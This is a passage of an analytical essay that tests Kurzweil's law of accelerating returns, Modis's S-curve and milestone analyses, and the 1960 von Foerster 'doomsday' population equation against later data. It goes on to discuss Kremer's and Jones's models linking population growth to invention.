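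If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the time a paradigm shift takes halves every decade. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that shifts took "only a few years". If that means three, a shift should take about six months in 2026, 17 days in 2061 and two days in 2091. Applied to the past, the same rule contradicts his essay. It implies that a shift took 96 years in 1951 and about 3,000 years in 1901, but Kurzweil says that by AD 1000 a shift needed only a century or two. Getting from a century or two down to three years takes five or six halvings. At one a decade, they would all fall after about 1940, and the pace of change would not have risen at all in the previous nine centuries. But Kurzweil says the nineteenth century alone brought more change than the nine centuries before it. He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so halvings should have been slower in the past. In that case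 the totals for the twentieth century, which assume ten full doublings, are wrong.

The history of computing, his best-documented case, does not show paradigms getting shorter either. Electromechanical machines were in use for the 1890 census and remained the main type for about half a century. Relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors followed within about twenty years. Integrated circuits date from around 1958, and computers still use them nearly seventy years later. Kurzweil could answer that the doubling applies to technology as a whole and not to each field. But checking the claim of two paradigm shifts a year in 2026 would require a complete list of shifts across all technology, which nobody has.

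The 2005 book restates the claim in a form that readers can easily take too far. In the historian Bess's summary in *Appendix L*, the achievements of the twentieth century equal twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, the next such doubling will take fourteen years, and the one after that seven, "and so on". Bess considers the reasoning absurd, and halving the time with every step would indeed make progress infinite in 2028. If the rate instead doubles every decade, there is no such end date, and successive twenty-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years.

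### Computing after 2001

Kurzweil's formula for computing is much easier to test. It gives about 10^17 calculations per second per $1,000 for 2026, and about half that for the start of 2025. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at $1,999, or roughly $1,080 in 2000 dollars. The company rates the card at about 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second in its crudest arithmetic, which uses four-bit numbers and skips some multiplications by zero. Crude arithmetic is a fair choice because Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onwards assume simple neural-network calculations that cost at least a hundred times less than conventional ones. By this count the card is about sixteen times too slow, but only four years behind schedule, since the formula reaches its speed in 2021. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the card manages about 10^14 operations a second and is eight years behind.

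Kurzweil's formula, published 24 years earlier, therefore predicted the level of computing power per dollar fairly well. It was less accurate on the doubling time, which it predicted would fall from 14 or 15 months in 2000 to under 11 by 2025. From the formula's value for 2000 to the card of 2025, computing power per dollar doubled about every 15 months. Even with the gain from cruder arithmetic, then, growth was no faster than the formula's rate for 2000, and in 32-bit arithmetic the doubling time was about 20 months. This is only one card, and its price leaves out the rest of the computer, but including the rest would make the result worse for the formula. Computing power per dollar has continued to grow exponentially since 2001, but its growth rate has not visibly risen.

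Kurzweil's reasoning is partly physical. He argued that as transistors shrank, twice as many fitted on a chip every two years and each ran twice as fast. Since the mid-2000s, however, clock speeds have risen much more slowly. The doubling of transistor numbers had not been speeding up either. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, points out that Gordon Moore's original 1965 law had the number doubling every year, and that Moore had lengthened this to two years by 1975.

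Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied that his trends become clearer as more machines are added, and asked whether Lanier thought some device from about 1901 offered more performance for its price than those of 2001. No such device exists, but this shows only that computers improved. Testing whether their percentage rate of improvement rose requires comparing early machines with late ones, and a few expensive calculators from before 1940 strongly affect the result.

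### S-curves made of S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, accepts that new S-curves follow old ones but expects the whole series to level off too. His examples are the discovery of the stable elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, which came in three waves. In both cases, a larger S-curve fits the total. A chemist who had seen three waves of discovery would have been wrong to expect them to continue forever, because the number of stable elements is limited.

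Modis and Kurzweil also interpret shortening cycles in opposite ways. In Modis's model, a large S-curve is made up of smaller ones, which are short at the beginning, longest in the middle, and short again near the ceiling. He imagines a worker who loads boxes for a computer manufacturer and notices that the product names change three times as often as they used to. By his table, the technology behind the products is then about 87 per cent exhausted. Kurzweil would take the same change as a sign of acceleration. Deciding between the two interpretations also requires knowing whether each new product improves on the last by as much as before.

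Modis tries to show that the ceilings are near. By his measure, an S-curve is 15 per cent below the matching exponential when it reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for about sevenfold growth. He also uses the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth begins to affect society seriously. He notes that a true exponential has no knee, but argues that no growth process can matter much to society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size, just as a seedling is still small enough for rabbits to eat. He concludes from oil production, transistors and population that at most fourteenfold growth remains after the knee.

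This rule has little support. A technology can transform society at a thousandth of its physical limit, and the growth of seedlings is no evidence against that. Modis also shows that early data are a poor guide to where growth will level off. The S-curve he fits to world population in the twentieth century levels off below ten billion, but the one he fits to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take up to 75 per cent.

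Modis's forecasts have had mixed results. In 2005 he calculated that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would grow from 18 per cent to a ceiling of 33 per cent in ten years, though he expected another wave of growth eventually. More than nine in ten American adults now use the internet, as do more than two-thirds of people worldwide. In 2012 he wrote that the number of transistors on a chip would grow at most eightfold before levelling off. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion that year, and the one in its 2025 card has 92 billion. That thirteenfold increase is more than Modis forecast, but far less than the roughly sixtyfold increase that Moore's law would have predicted with a doubling every two years.

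Modis's criticism of Kurzweil's statistics is stronger. In his book, Kurzweil draws an exponential through a chart of American economic output and cites a high correlation as evidence of a good fit. But a correlation measures how closely two curves rise together, not how well one fits the other. Two straight lines have a perfect correlation even if one is nearly flat and the other nearly vertical. Modis instead added up the gaps between each curve and the data, and found that an S-curve fitted American output about three times better than the exponential.

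### Milestones since the Big Bang

A chart near the start of the 2005 book covers a far longer period. It shows the gaps between major events in the history of the universe, life and technology shrinking steadily from billions of years to a few years. Modis (2002) had collected the data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, where he combined thirteen lists of turning points from different scientific sources. He grouped 302 entries into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a cluster that contains the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

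To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. Halving the gap after a milestone therefore doubles the change attributed to it. The data contain no separate measurement of change, so a list that becomes more crowded towards the present will always show acceleration, whatever the events were.

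Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his lists. Only one dated list, Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", covers the whole period. Another arrived without dates, so Modis added them, and one consists of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted some of the data on the internet as a class assignment. Modis also raises the possibility that there has been no acceleration at all. People remember fewer events the further back they look, which alone would make the listed events cluster towards the present. Someone once told Modis to include Facebook because it was as important as the internet, but he doubted that people a thousand years from now would know what it was. Combining many lists does not remove this bias, because their compilers all lived at about the same time.

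The two curves Modis fitted gave very different dates for future milestones:

| Future milestone | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

His exponential describes growth per milestone, not per year. Each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each gap is less than half as long as the one before. If this pattern had held, milestones would have come every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later.

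Some twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis published an update under the same title, noting that none of the milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He thought that achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together make up the milestone due around 2033 on the S-curve. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next in about 2050 to 2052. AI therefore came at least eight years earlier than the S-curve's date, but under the exponential, five milestones were due by 2021. The record is much closer to the S-curve, though Modis both made the forecast and decides what counts as a milestone.

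The physicists Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) also found accelerating change in such lists. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, they fitted hyperbolas to two lists, and the curves reach infinity in 2029 and 2027. The first curve implies that by 2026, milestones on the scale of agriculture or the industrial revolution should have been arriving about every 18 months. The physicists explain the pattern by supposing that new things come from combining old ones. Ten elements can form 1,023 combinations and twenty can form more than a million, so the opportunities for invention grow much faster than the number of things available to combine.

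However, they do not expect the total to become infinite. Their equations give an infinite total only if time is treated as continuous. If the system instead changes in steps, each step adds a finite number of new things, so the total always stays finite, however fast it rises. They also warn against using their fitted values for long-term prediction, because the continuous version departs further from the stepwise one as the supposed date of infinity approaches.

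Kurzweil rejects the chart as a basis for forecasts. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line into the future, Kurzweil called this "utterly invalid". The chart has a logarithmic time axis, on which the distance from ten billion years ago to one billion is the same as from ten years ago to one. The present is infinitely far along such an axis, so the line cannot reach today or continue into the future. Kurzweil wrote that the only point of these charts was to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated in the past. If events crowd toward the present only because the charts' compilers remembered recent ones better, the charts do not establish past acceleration either.

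### Aircraft and life expectancy

Some technologies improved quickly for decades and then stopped. The speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003. According to Kurzweil, transport has paused at the top of an S-curve because communication now serves many of the purposes people used to travel for. He still expected new paradigms in transport, but thought there was little pressure to find them. He also wrote that exponential growth applies specifically to the processing and movement of information.

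Video calls have replaced some journeys, so the reply has some force. But it considerably narrows the law, which the 2001 essay says "applies to all of technology". It also makes the law harder to test. If continued improvement confirms the law, and a stall only shows that people no longer needed improvement, no technology's record could count against it. A test would have to use a field where demand is clearly unmet.

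Medicine is such a field. In *The Singularity*, a talk he gave at 53, Kurzweil said that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth and more than a hundred days a year by the time he spoke. He expected that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, faster than people aged. In the United States it rose by about two months a year over that decade. Neither of his explanations for aircraft applies here, because people wanted longer lives as much as ever and Kurzweil regards biology as an information technology.

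### The forecasting record

Kurzweil often cites his past forecasts as support for the law. In 2010 he wrote that of 108 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94 per cent. He later assessed a fuller set of 147 predictions and put the figure at 86 per cent.

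In *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the science journalist John Rennie argued that Kurzweil scored his own predictions generously. Kurzweil had predicted that computer displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes, and he counted this as correct because some such systems existed. He also said that three-dimensional chips were in common use, although according to a 2008 market survey they would make up only about 6 per cent of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015. His other predictions for 2009 included self-driving cars on intelligent highways and uninterrupted economic growth through 2019. Rennie also thought that some of the successes were unoriginal. Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that society would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but the French had already been buying train tickets on Minitel terminals for years.

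The number of predictions that came true is weak evidence for the law, because many of them would also have followed from steady exponential growth in computing, which few people dispute. Only forecasts that need a rising growth rate can distinguish the law from that simpler view, and those on computing power per dollar and on life expectancy have done worse than the rest.

Several of his forecasts about machines have nevertheless held up better than critics expected. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing capacity by 2010, and the fastest did so two or three years late. He also expected that computers would learn to read and understand documents during the 2010s, and would then read the world's literature. Language models, which learn from vast collections of text, do something very close to this, and became widely useful only a few years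 later than he predicted. In 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered his forecast of an AI that could pass as human by 2029 highly unrealistic. Kurzweil had bet $20,000 on it against the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. The date looks far more reasonable now, although AI has not developed the way he expected. He thought researchers would copy the design of the human brain, with the help of scanning robots the size of blood cells.

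In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) traces the later date mainly to an extrapolation of computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to greatly disrupt human society. Kurzweil argues that even large errors in these estimates move his dates by only a few years, because computing power grows so fast. This argument depends on doubling times continuing to shrink. If that disruption takes a thousand times more computation than he guessed, his fitted formula delays the singularity by about seven years, but the doubling time of 15 months seen since 2000 would delay it by more than twelve.

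## What did the 1960 "doomsday" equation predict, and why did it fail?

Kurzweil's singularity is still nineteen years away, but an older forecast, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, has already reached its date. In *Doomsday*, published in the journal Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The paper is about population, but its reasoning depends on technology because it assumes that people get better at feeding and protecting themselves as their numbers grow.

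### Growth that speeds up with numbers

Biologists usually expect a population to follow an S-curve, because animals in a closed space compete for the same food. Fruit flies in milk bottles behave much like this, but people had not. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings for the human population, which passed each one without a pause.

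Von Foerster and colleagues thought people were different because they could communicate. In game-theory terms, creatures that cannot communicate well play a game with many players, in which one player's gain is almost always another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, until the whole population effectively becomes a single player with nature as its opponent. A bigger coalition may protect its members better, so the growth rate could rise as the population grew, instead of falling.

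Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. The paper assumes that a rises as a power of N:

a = a0 · N^(1/k)

dN/dt = a · N = a0 · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants. Dividing both sides of the second equation by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives k · N^(−1/k) = a0 · (t0 − t), where t0 is a date that has to come from the data. Solving for N gives the doomsday equation:

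N = K/(t0 − t)^k, where K = (k/a0)^k

This is hyperbolic growth, and t0 is the date at which N becomes infinite. The paper introduces the growth rate, a, as only "a weak function" of N, but the data gave a k very close to 1. At k = 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does.

### The 24 estimates

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to be copied from one another. They then chose the three constants that brought the curve closest to the estimates:

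t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50

K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11

k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the formula gives the world's population as roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but a margin of five and a half years either way makes the exact day meaningless. According to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the date was a joke.

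In the formula, N doubles when (t0 − t)^k halves, which happens when the time left until t0 shrinks to 2^(−1/k), or 0.497, of what it was. Each doubling therefore takes about half (0.503) of the remaining time. The paper gives this factor as 0.445, which does not follow from its own equations. For 1960, the correct factor gives a doubling time of 34 years, and the printed one gives 30. The population took about 38 years to double from its 1960 level.

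To show that the date was reliable, the paper calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his day, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It puts the error in 1960 at about ten years. But these margins cover only the uncertainty in past estimates, not the chance that the formula will stop being true. The date also changes with the data. Taagepera (2013), in *A world population growth model*, notes that a similar curve fitted 1,500 years of growth up to 1900 but reached infinity in about 2000.

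Von Foerster and his colleagues also applied their formula to the past. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single person about 200 billion years ago, which is several times the age of the universe. They accepted that the formula breaks down that far back, because its assumption about communication loses its meaning.

The paper predicts that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" instead of starving. Under its formula, nearly all the crowding comes in the last few months before doomsday. At the start of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion people, or about 3,900 per square mile of land, only slightly more crowded than Bangladesh is now. With one day left, each person would have about two square metres of land.

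### Prediction and count

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. Growth rates are averages for the ten years after each date.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
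| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | infinite | 0.9 so far |

For its first three decades, the formula underestimated the world's population. The two matched late in 1993, almost exactly halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula's accuracy began to falter in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, dates the halfway point to 1994 and says the population was still above the formula's figure then, but by current estimates the two were nearly equal. By 2010 the formula's figure was more than 50 per cent too high, and by 2020 it was more than three times the actual population.

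World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year and has been falling for most of the time since. The growth rate in the formula kept rising, and overtook the real rate in about 1975. The formula's population total took nearly twenty more years to overtake the real one, because in the 1960s the real population had grown faster than the formula predicted. Medicine and sanitation had cut death rates by then, while birth rates were still high.

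In July 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. The world then had about 4.1 billion people, while the formula gave 3.6 billion. In September 1987 *Science* published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a note by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, which he lists in *Papers on World Population*. The population was then about 7 per cent above the formula. But anyone who checked only the totals would have missed that this lead was shrinking, because the population was growing at about 1.8 per cent a year and the formula required 2.5.

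### The argument in Science

Critics responded before new counts were available. In March 1961 Science printed several letters, including one from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, and a reply from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. A second exchange, with the demographer Ansley Coale, followed in June.

The dispute was partly over method. Demographers normally forecast population from separate assumptions about births and deaths at each age. Von Foerster and his colleagues instead used a single growth rate that depended only on the number of people. Their approach could represent growth that sped up, which the demographers' assumptions of stability tended to rule out, but it could not account separately for a fall in births.

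In April 1962 the three published another reply, on "projections" versus "forecasts" in population studies. A projection works out what would follow from certain assumptions, whether or not the person making it believes them, while a forecast says what will happen. The original paper contains both. Its subtitle says only that the population will approach infinity if it grows as it has in the past, and population counts can't refute a conditional claim like that. But the text also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and that the gap between birth and death rates is widening every minute, though that gap began to close within a decade.

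Once demographers expected families to get smaller, they could allow for this in their forecasts. Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997) reported a study, discussed there by the demographer Wolfgang Lutz, in which the population, then 5.8 billion, might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years but would probably never double again. The 1960 formula predicted that it would pass 11.6 billion in 2011.

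### Smaller families

The coalition argument explains why deaths would fall, since people who cooperate can fight hunger and disease, but not why births would stay high. In about 1960 there were roughly 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that rate the population could not have grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year even if nobody had died, and the formula required faster growth than that from about 1999. By 2023 it required more than 25 per cent, roughly the growth rate if every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year and nobody died. The equation would therefore have failed well before its doomsday date even if families had stayed as large as they were in 1960.

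Instead families shrank, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. In Newsweek, Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less so of the paper, whose last section discusses how to bring births down. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would keep the population at a chosen level. By the paper's estimate, this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. It mentions measures such as legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and jokes about sending people into space with no permit to return.

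The paper was thus right about family size but expected the change to be extraordinarily difficult, and harder each year. A reader in Nova Scotia came closer to what happened, in a letter she sent to von Foerster in November 1960, which MacEachern (2026) describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. She wrote that overpopulation would soon cease to be a problem if women could have only the children they wanted, and that doctors offered them only "half safe" birth control. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with her wholeheartedly. Some governments did later use coercion, most notably China's, but birth rates also fell steeply in countries that did not.

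By 2026, the year of the predicted doomsday, the world's population was about 8.3 billion, and demographers in dozens of countries, from South Korea to much of Western Europe, were concerned about falling birth rates (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*).

### How seriously von Foerster meant it

Science marked the anniversary with Javier Birchenall's essay "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with a new kind of model and early successes, but misses that it was tongue-in-cheek. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to use a fixed model to predict the future of a system that adapts. He also wanted people to limit population growth before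 the planet's finite resources did.

The paper clearly supports the second part of this account, since it says people can take control of their own numbers and need not wait for famine. The first part depends more on Rocha's memory of the conversations, because the paper never says its model is hopeless and even argues that technology has kept pace with population for over 100 generations and will do so for at least three more.

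MacEachern finds it hard to tell what von Foerster intended, even from von Foerster's private papers. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in Science without ever saying it was a joke. In an early draft, humanity would "choke" on doomsday instead of being squeezed. When Science sent him a letter it planned to publish, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering reply, then had to revise his reply in a hurry after learning that the letter was a joke. According to MacEachern, he never wrote about human population again. MacEachern told Newsweek he doubted that von Foerster and his two co-authors expected humanity to end on the predicted day.

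At the time, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race", and his equations as earnest and scholarly. Whether he believed the date doesn't change how well the equation performed, but it does affect what critics can accuse him of. If he meant the equation as a warning, he was asking for smaller families, although the fall in births had little to do with any control mechanism of the kind he proposed.

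### Yakovenko's refit

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population. In a simple hyperbola, N = C/(t0 − t) for a constant C, so 1/N = (t0 − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at t0, the date when the population would become infinite. From about 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, within the margin of error the 1960 paper gave.

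The hyperbola seemed to describe two thousand years of growth, but Yakovenko found that it fit well for only about three hundred, starting around 1700. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC the population grew at a very low, roughly constant rate, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up slowly for several thousand years, along a curve that would not have reached infinity until 3130. Yakovenko's curve for this period gives about 190 million people for the year 1, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million. In about 1693 the number of people added each year quadrupled as the new pattern began.

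Researchers who agree that fast growth has ended disagree about when it ended. Yakovenko dates the departure from the hyperbola to after 2000, because the points visibly leave his line then. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* puts the change in 1966, and Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, put it in about 1970. The earlier dates fit the growth rates better. On a straight line, 1/N would fall by the same amount every decade, but it fell less than half as much in the 1990s as in the 1960s. The points were still near the line in 2000 because the population had first moved towards it unusually fast and then slowed down.

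Yakovenko next replaced the hyperbola with a curve that never reaches infinity. In simplified form it is:

N = C/√((t0 − t)² + τ²)

Here τ is 32 years. Far from 2030, the extra term hardly matters and the curve is nearly a hyperbola. Close to 2030, the term keeps the denominator above zero, so the predicted population peaks at 8.23 billion that year and then falls as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

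This forecast already looks doubtful. The world has 8.3 billion people, slightly more than the curve's maximum, although Yakovenko used World Bank figures that run a little below the UN's. The population is growing by more than 0.8 per cent a year, twice the curve's rate for 2026. The curve's percentage growth is fastest in 1998, about thirty years after actual percentage growth peaked. The predicted population peak in 2030 results largely from the chosen formula, which is symmetrical and so turns every slowdown near t0 into a decline. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier used another formula, in which the population levels off without falling.

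Zaccone and Trachenko use a single equation containing a number that is positive when a larger population makes growth speed up and negative when it makes growth slow down. The doomsday formula approximates the positive case. To match the data, they change the number from 0.072 to −0.032 in about 1970. The equation describes this shift accurately but would not have predicted it in 1960. They suggest that rising education may have caused the shift. Even with the slower pattern, the equation gives 74 billion people in 2260, which they call unsustainable.

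Forecasts of population collapse have been no more accurate than forecasts of explosive growth. *Footprints to singularity* predicted that the world population would peak at 7.2 to 7.6 billion between 2018 and 2023 and then collapse. The population passed 8 billion in 2022 and is still growing.

### Why the fit was not enough

Yakovenko explains the hyperbola differently from the 1960 paper. In his account, more people extracted more fossil fuel, and the fuel supported more people. He found that carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population between 1700 and 2000. His explanation leads to almost the same equation as von Foerster's coalitions, so we cannot tell from the population record alone which explanation is right, or whether either is. In both accounts, growth can speed up only while better living conditions lead people to have more surviving children. They did so until the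 1960s, and no one could have learned from earlier centuries' population estimates that they were about to stop.

The same weakness affects similar fits to economic data. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* calculates that von Foerster's method, applied to world economic output from the year 1 to 1973, would have given an excellent fit and predicted an "economic doomsday" of infinite output on Saturday, 23 July 2005.

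## Did progress stop accelerating around 1960 because population growth did?

In 2019 the American blogger Scott Alexander argued that the fall in birth rates that made the doomsday equation fail also ended a much longer acceleration in technology and wealth. He credited most of the ideas in his essay to the AI researcher Paul Christiano and warned that they were very speculative. On this account, for thousands of years more people made more inventions, inventions raised the yield of the land, and the extra food supported more people. This loop ran faster as the population grew, so the world economy's doubling time fell from millennia to decades.

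The loop broke around 1960, when people kept getting richer but no longer had more children as a result. They bought machines instead, which let each worker produce more but did not add to the number of inventors because, as Alexander put it, "tractors can't invent things". He expected growth to continue at a constant rate unless AI one day let people turn money into researchers again.

Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* (2017) lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. The first doubling after the year 1 took 1,000 years, and the following ones took about 600 years, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, before the next took 20. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, so on these figures growth was still accelerating after 1960. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also describes world output as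 following an accelerating curve until 1973.

Alexander attributes the theory to von Foerster, but the 1960 paper argued from coalitions and had no equation for technology. Economists supplied one later.

### The ideas equation

The half of the loop that runs from people to inventions has a standard formula, the ideas equation:

growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning how much people can produce with given labour, land and machines. L is the number of people looking for new ideas, which rises and falls with the population if a fixed share of people do this. The constant δ sets how productive they are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate, and if it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 per cent. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvement gets harder. It gets no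 harder if β is 0, while if β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

The equation uses the total number of researchers because any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. A million workers need a million computers, but someone only has to write the program once.

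Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added the other half of the loop, from inventions to people. He followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that people multiply whenever their income is above a certain level, until crowding on the land brings it back down. Better technology then produces more people instead of richer ones. Let s be land's share of output. Income per person is proportional to A/L^s, and if it always returns to the same level, A must rise in proportion to L^s. Putting this into the ideas equation gives

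growth rate of L = constant · L^(λ − sβ)

In Kremer's simplest version, λ is 1 and β is 0, so a population twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the doomsday equation. More generally, growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than sβ.

In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback between population and technology can also end. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so incomes rise gradually as progress speeds up, and at high incomes people have fewer children. From then on, L no longer depends on A. If L grows at a steady n per cent a year, A can grow at a constant rate only when L^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so that rate is λn/β. Steady growth in the number of researchers therefore produces steady growth in technology, with no acceleration. If their number stops growing and β is above zero, technology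 improves by a smaller percentage each year. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, shows that living standards would eventually stagnate if the population shrank.

Alexander expected a constant population to bring a constant growth rate, which is true only if β is zero. But the world has nearly three times as many people as in 1960. If β were zero and λ were 1, technology should now be improving nearly three times as fast as it did then, and it isn't. The theory can fit the decades since 1960 only if β is above zero. Jones estimates that β is roughly 3 for the American economy. With a β of 3, a growth rate of 1 per cent would halve in 33 years if the number of researchers stopped rising.

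However, a large β makes the earlier acceleration harder to explain. If λ is 1, β is 3 and land's share s is a third, the exponent λ − sβ is zero, and population would have grown at a constant rate throughout history. With a land share of a tenth, which Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, the exponent is 0.7 and growth still accelerates. His fits to the historical data put the exponent between 0.9 and 1.4, which is hard to reconcile with a large β unless β was smaller in the past. One set of values therefore does not easily explain both the acceleration and its end.

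### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested his model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster, and the fitted line showed almost no growth at zero population, as the simple model predicts. The relation later broke down, and at the present population of 8.3 billion it would imply growth of 4.3 per cent a year, about five times the actual rate.

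Two series that both rise may be unrelated, so Kremer looked for places where population had differed and ideas could not travel. At the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly cut off contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced further by 1500.

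| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island died out. Kremer calculated that the probability of this order arising by chance was 1 in 24 for four regions and 1 in 120 for five.

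This is better evidence that population affects invention than the long series, because the regions could not borrow from each other. But there are only five regions, and the larger land masses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the gaps between them. The Americas were about six times as densely populated as it predicts, and to match the Old World, Kremer had to make the effect of population about six times as strong as in his own regression.

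### Where the ancient figures come from

Much of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is about the sources of these series. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the faster growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older hyperbolic trend.

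Ancient figures for output are even weaker, because historians mostly calculated them from population. The series that the economist David Roodman used in 2020 starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is four million people times $400 each, an estimate of the cost of bare subsistence. De Long worked out early incomes from how fast the population was growing. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that De Long took his population figures from Kremer, and that the other main series, by Angus Maddison, relies heavily before 1500 on the same population atlas that Kremer used. De Long warns in his notes on the Equitable Growth website that agreement with other authorities does not make his estimates correct. Because the ancient output figures are largely derived from population, they cannot serve as separate evidence that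 population drove output.

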